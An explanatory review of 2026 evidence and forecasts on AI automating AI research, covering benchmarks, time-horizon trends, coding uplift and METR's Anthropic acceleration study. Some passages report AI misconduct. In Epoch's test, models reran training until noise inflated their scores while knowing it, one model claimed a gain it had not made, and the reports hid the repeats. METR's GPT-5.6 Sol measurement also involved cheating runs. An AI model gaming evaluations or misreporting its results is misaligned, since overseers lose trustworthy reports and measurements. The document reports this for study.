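In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted 68% of human fixes. Even with that rate counted as a full score, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. They rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code and some for not fixing the bug.

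That gap may be fairly easy to close. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments the way a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a much larger difference between tasks that AI can check for itself and tasks it cannot. A researcher at Redwood, an AI safety organization, gave AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. With occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They could write their own tests and keep correcting mistakes until the tests passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project.

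On an AI research task that was difficult but easy to check, the agents made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

The same author estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. Typical work inside AI companies was harder than METR's tasks by another factor of two or three. The combined gap is a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. At the author's 2025 doubling time of about 3.5 months, closing it would take 19 to 21 months, which is close to FutureSearch's 18.3 for feedback loops and far above Lifland's 6 or Jurkovic's 3. The comparison is rough because it rests on one person's estimates and the gap includes some difficulty with ideas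 as well as feedback. It also gives the faster forecasts some support, because AI was already completing month-long, easily checked projects at least half the time in early 2026.

Redwood Research's author shortened their timelines in response to all this, raising their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. They were as impressed by the coding results as Clark, but their estimate is half of his because little AI research consists of tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas.

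When research does have a good measure of success, AI can outdo people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measured success, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

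Epoch AI set a harder problem in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

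Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out, so a person would have to check everything. The task had a numerical score, but noise could raise it without any real progress.

Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Carrying out a known idea was therefore difficult in itself. This is one test built around one discovery, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

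In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies and had the studies' original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they separate engineering from the rest of research, which benchmark scores do not. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues on similar grounds that tests limited to narrow, checkable tasks are weak evidence that automated research is near.

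The best models of November also fell short in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

AI companies can observe their own research directly, but Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal measure of capability had risen steadily. It attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November,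 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

The October report and the interview remark could both be true if AI does a large share of the work on each new model while the overall pace stays the same, or if the pace picked up after October. For now, the report is better evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research because, unlike the remark, it is backed by measurements.

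## Deciding whether a faster trend means accelerating progress

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best AI systems doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three and a half to four months. At the faster end of that range it grows about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers much more than METR's coding tasks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

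The change looked smaller at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the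 harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not check.

The same proportional increase in human task time can make tasks much harder for AI or only slightly harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and time horizons would grow faster in the easier range even if underlying progress was steady. That may explain some of the growth up to 2024, but not what came after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours nine months later, a doubling roughly every four months.

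### Explanations for the faster trend

The faster trend could be the start of a lasting acceleration, either because AI is speeding up AI research or because each doubling is easier than the last. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo thought a likelier cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. AI companies began scaling it up rapidly in 2024, but they could not keep up that pace once it used most of their training compute. Growth would then fall back toward its long-run average. Kokotajlo also noted that other benchmarks had sped up, including some where there was no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth.

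Even a temporary speedup would leave a permanent gain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than at the old rate, or two years ahead of the old trend.

Another possible explanation is that the tests measure the skills AI companies train for. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and automatically scorable. The trend could then be real for such tasks but exaggerate progress on the rest of AI research. More than one of these explanations may be right, and forecasters cannot distinguish between them using the past trend alone.

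### Exponential and superexponential curves

Alongside the benchmarks and gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic published a simpler one that extends the trend in 80% time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put the required horizon at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and they gave similar weight to exponential and superexponential growth.

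With exponential growth, n doublings take 4.5 × n months. A one-month horizon (160 working hours) is 640 times as long as 15 minutes. That is 9.3 doublings, or 42 months. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. The total is a geometric series:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n)

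| Target horizon | Doublings | Months if exponential | Months if superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | no end | never | 45 |

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks toward zero, so the total can never exceed 45 months. At 45 months, around the end of 2028, the horizon becomes infinite. Raising the target from one month to ten years adds 31 months to the exponential forecast but only nine to the superexponential one.

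These figures assume that AI research continues at its 2024 pace. The full method then adds the speedup from AI assistance, so even its "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially in calendar time.

### The dispute over the curve

The computational physicist who criticized the RE-Bench fit objected more strongly to this curve. The 45-month limit is the first doubling time divided by 10%, so it doesn't depend on the starting horizon. When one reader changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

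The forecasters replied that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the horizon had been 7.5 minutes, for instance, the next doubling would have taken 4.5/0.9, or 5 months, and the limit would have been 50 months away. This answers the objection, but the date still depends on the forecasters' 10% figure, which they chose by judgment. They later preferred 8%, which would move the limit from 45 months to 56.

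The critic also showed that two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fit METR's 11 data points about equally well, even though one gave an infinite time horizon before 2030 and the other had reached only a few months by then. The forecasters agreed with this point. METR had compared several curves for models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a finite date.

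The case for superexponential growth therefore rests mainly on theory. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The forecasters also argued that very long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can do a one-year project needs to learn little more to do a two-year one. The critic doubted this, because AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from and a year-long job usually requires an experienced person. The forecasters later said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their first argument is persuasive about the eventual shape of the curve, but it doesn't show whether growth becomes superexponential at horizons of hours, months or decades.

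A third objection was that the forecasting model had not produced the AI 2027 curve shown rising through METR's data in a widely shared graph. The forecasters acknowledged that the curve was a simplified illustration, found a bug in it and apologized. They added that their model's central path was lower in 2025, so new METR results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if the graph had shown that path. Those results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and provided little evidence about whether each doubling was taking less time than the last.

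The most consequential error was in the exponential formula for AI's speedup of research. With a speedup of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the formula gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply it only to the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5 and gives a halfway speedup of 1.87. Extended back to 2022, the faulty version gave a speedup of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down. Correcting it made the simpler method's median nine months later. Together with all the other corrections, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

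### Revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder later again. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old method gave January 2027 and the new model gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from smaller speedups before full coding automation, partly because the new model includes diminishing returns to research. Slower growth in computing power and staff, and treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research, each added about a year. Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, added the last year.

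The shape of the curve still had a large effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and switching to exponential growth moved it to 2034. But exponential growth at the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030, so a lasting shift to a faster steady pace would affect the forecast nearly as much as superexponential growth.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The slowdown that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared, and the AI Futures Project found that new models were still on the fast trend. The two forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the estimated 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At four months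 per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

### Saturation of METR's tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra went higher in case the faster trend was real. The faster trend would raise the record to 40 hours in a year, which was Cotra's 80th percentile.

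METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra did not take METR's estimate literally because its confidence interval was very wide. Cotra found it more convincing that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably.

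METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated by February. As fewer tasks remained hard for the models, small choices in the analysis affected the estimates more. When METR corrected a modeling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Compared with five hours in late 2025, they are compatible with anything from a marked slowdown to a dramatic acceleration.

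Building longer tasks may not fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, whereas several people can usually share a project that would take one person a year. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might manage projects of almost any size by splitting them up. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts this will work completely, because dividing up a big project well is itself a long task. Still, this possibility means a superexponential trend in time horizons would not by itself prove that AI progress was accelerating.

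### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying only on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed about how superexponential the trend was. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

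Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a steady rate:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder, with the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20x around May 2028.

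| Current coding uplift | Months to reach 20x |
|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 |
| 1.2x | 33 |
| 2x | 21 |
| 4x | 13 |

The target matters less than it does with time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure from the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. METR's trial with early-2025 models found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers. A later METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought the true effect was larger because some developers declined to take part or left out tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

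Evidence from Anthropic suggests a higher figure. In an April 2026 survey, the company's staff estimated an average uplift of 4x, although people may overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers. The speedup is smaller than the increase in code because people do more coding when it takes less effort, and some of the extra work is less valuable.

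The growth rate of coding uplift is also uncertain. Estimates from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. Lifland and colleagues adjusted this to about three and a half months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. Coding uplift is closer than time horizons to what forecasters want to predict, but they have far fewer good measurements of it.

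The forecasters' third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extend that relationship to the revenue they expect an Automated Coder to bring in. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how much computing power a company reserves for customers and its profit on each sale. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

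Kokotajlo got about the same date from all three methods and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to each method and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views.

They also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and by August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Coding uplift was especially far behind the scenario, partly because they had since decided that AI helped less in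 early 2025 than the scenario assumed.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR published more direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results. METR estimated from an internal index of many benchmarks that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR judged that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

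Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of that increase, or about 0.7, it would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027. This does not contradict their August range of 70–90%, because that range averaged many measures of progress, whereas the new comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

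The new forecasts are for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

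METR's report is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development, because it tries to separate AI's contribution from that of computing power. But the 1.7 figure is very uncertain. If the true pace were 1.5 and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI's speedup would be 1.25. The report also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speedup a month earlier. Most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable results, so companies' models may still be improving fastest at the tasks they are trained on. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from people who shortened their timelines after the report and from many skeptics.

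METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on judgment than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. These results suggest that the faster trend partly reflects what is easy to train and test, even if AI is also speeding up research.
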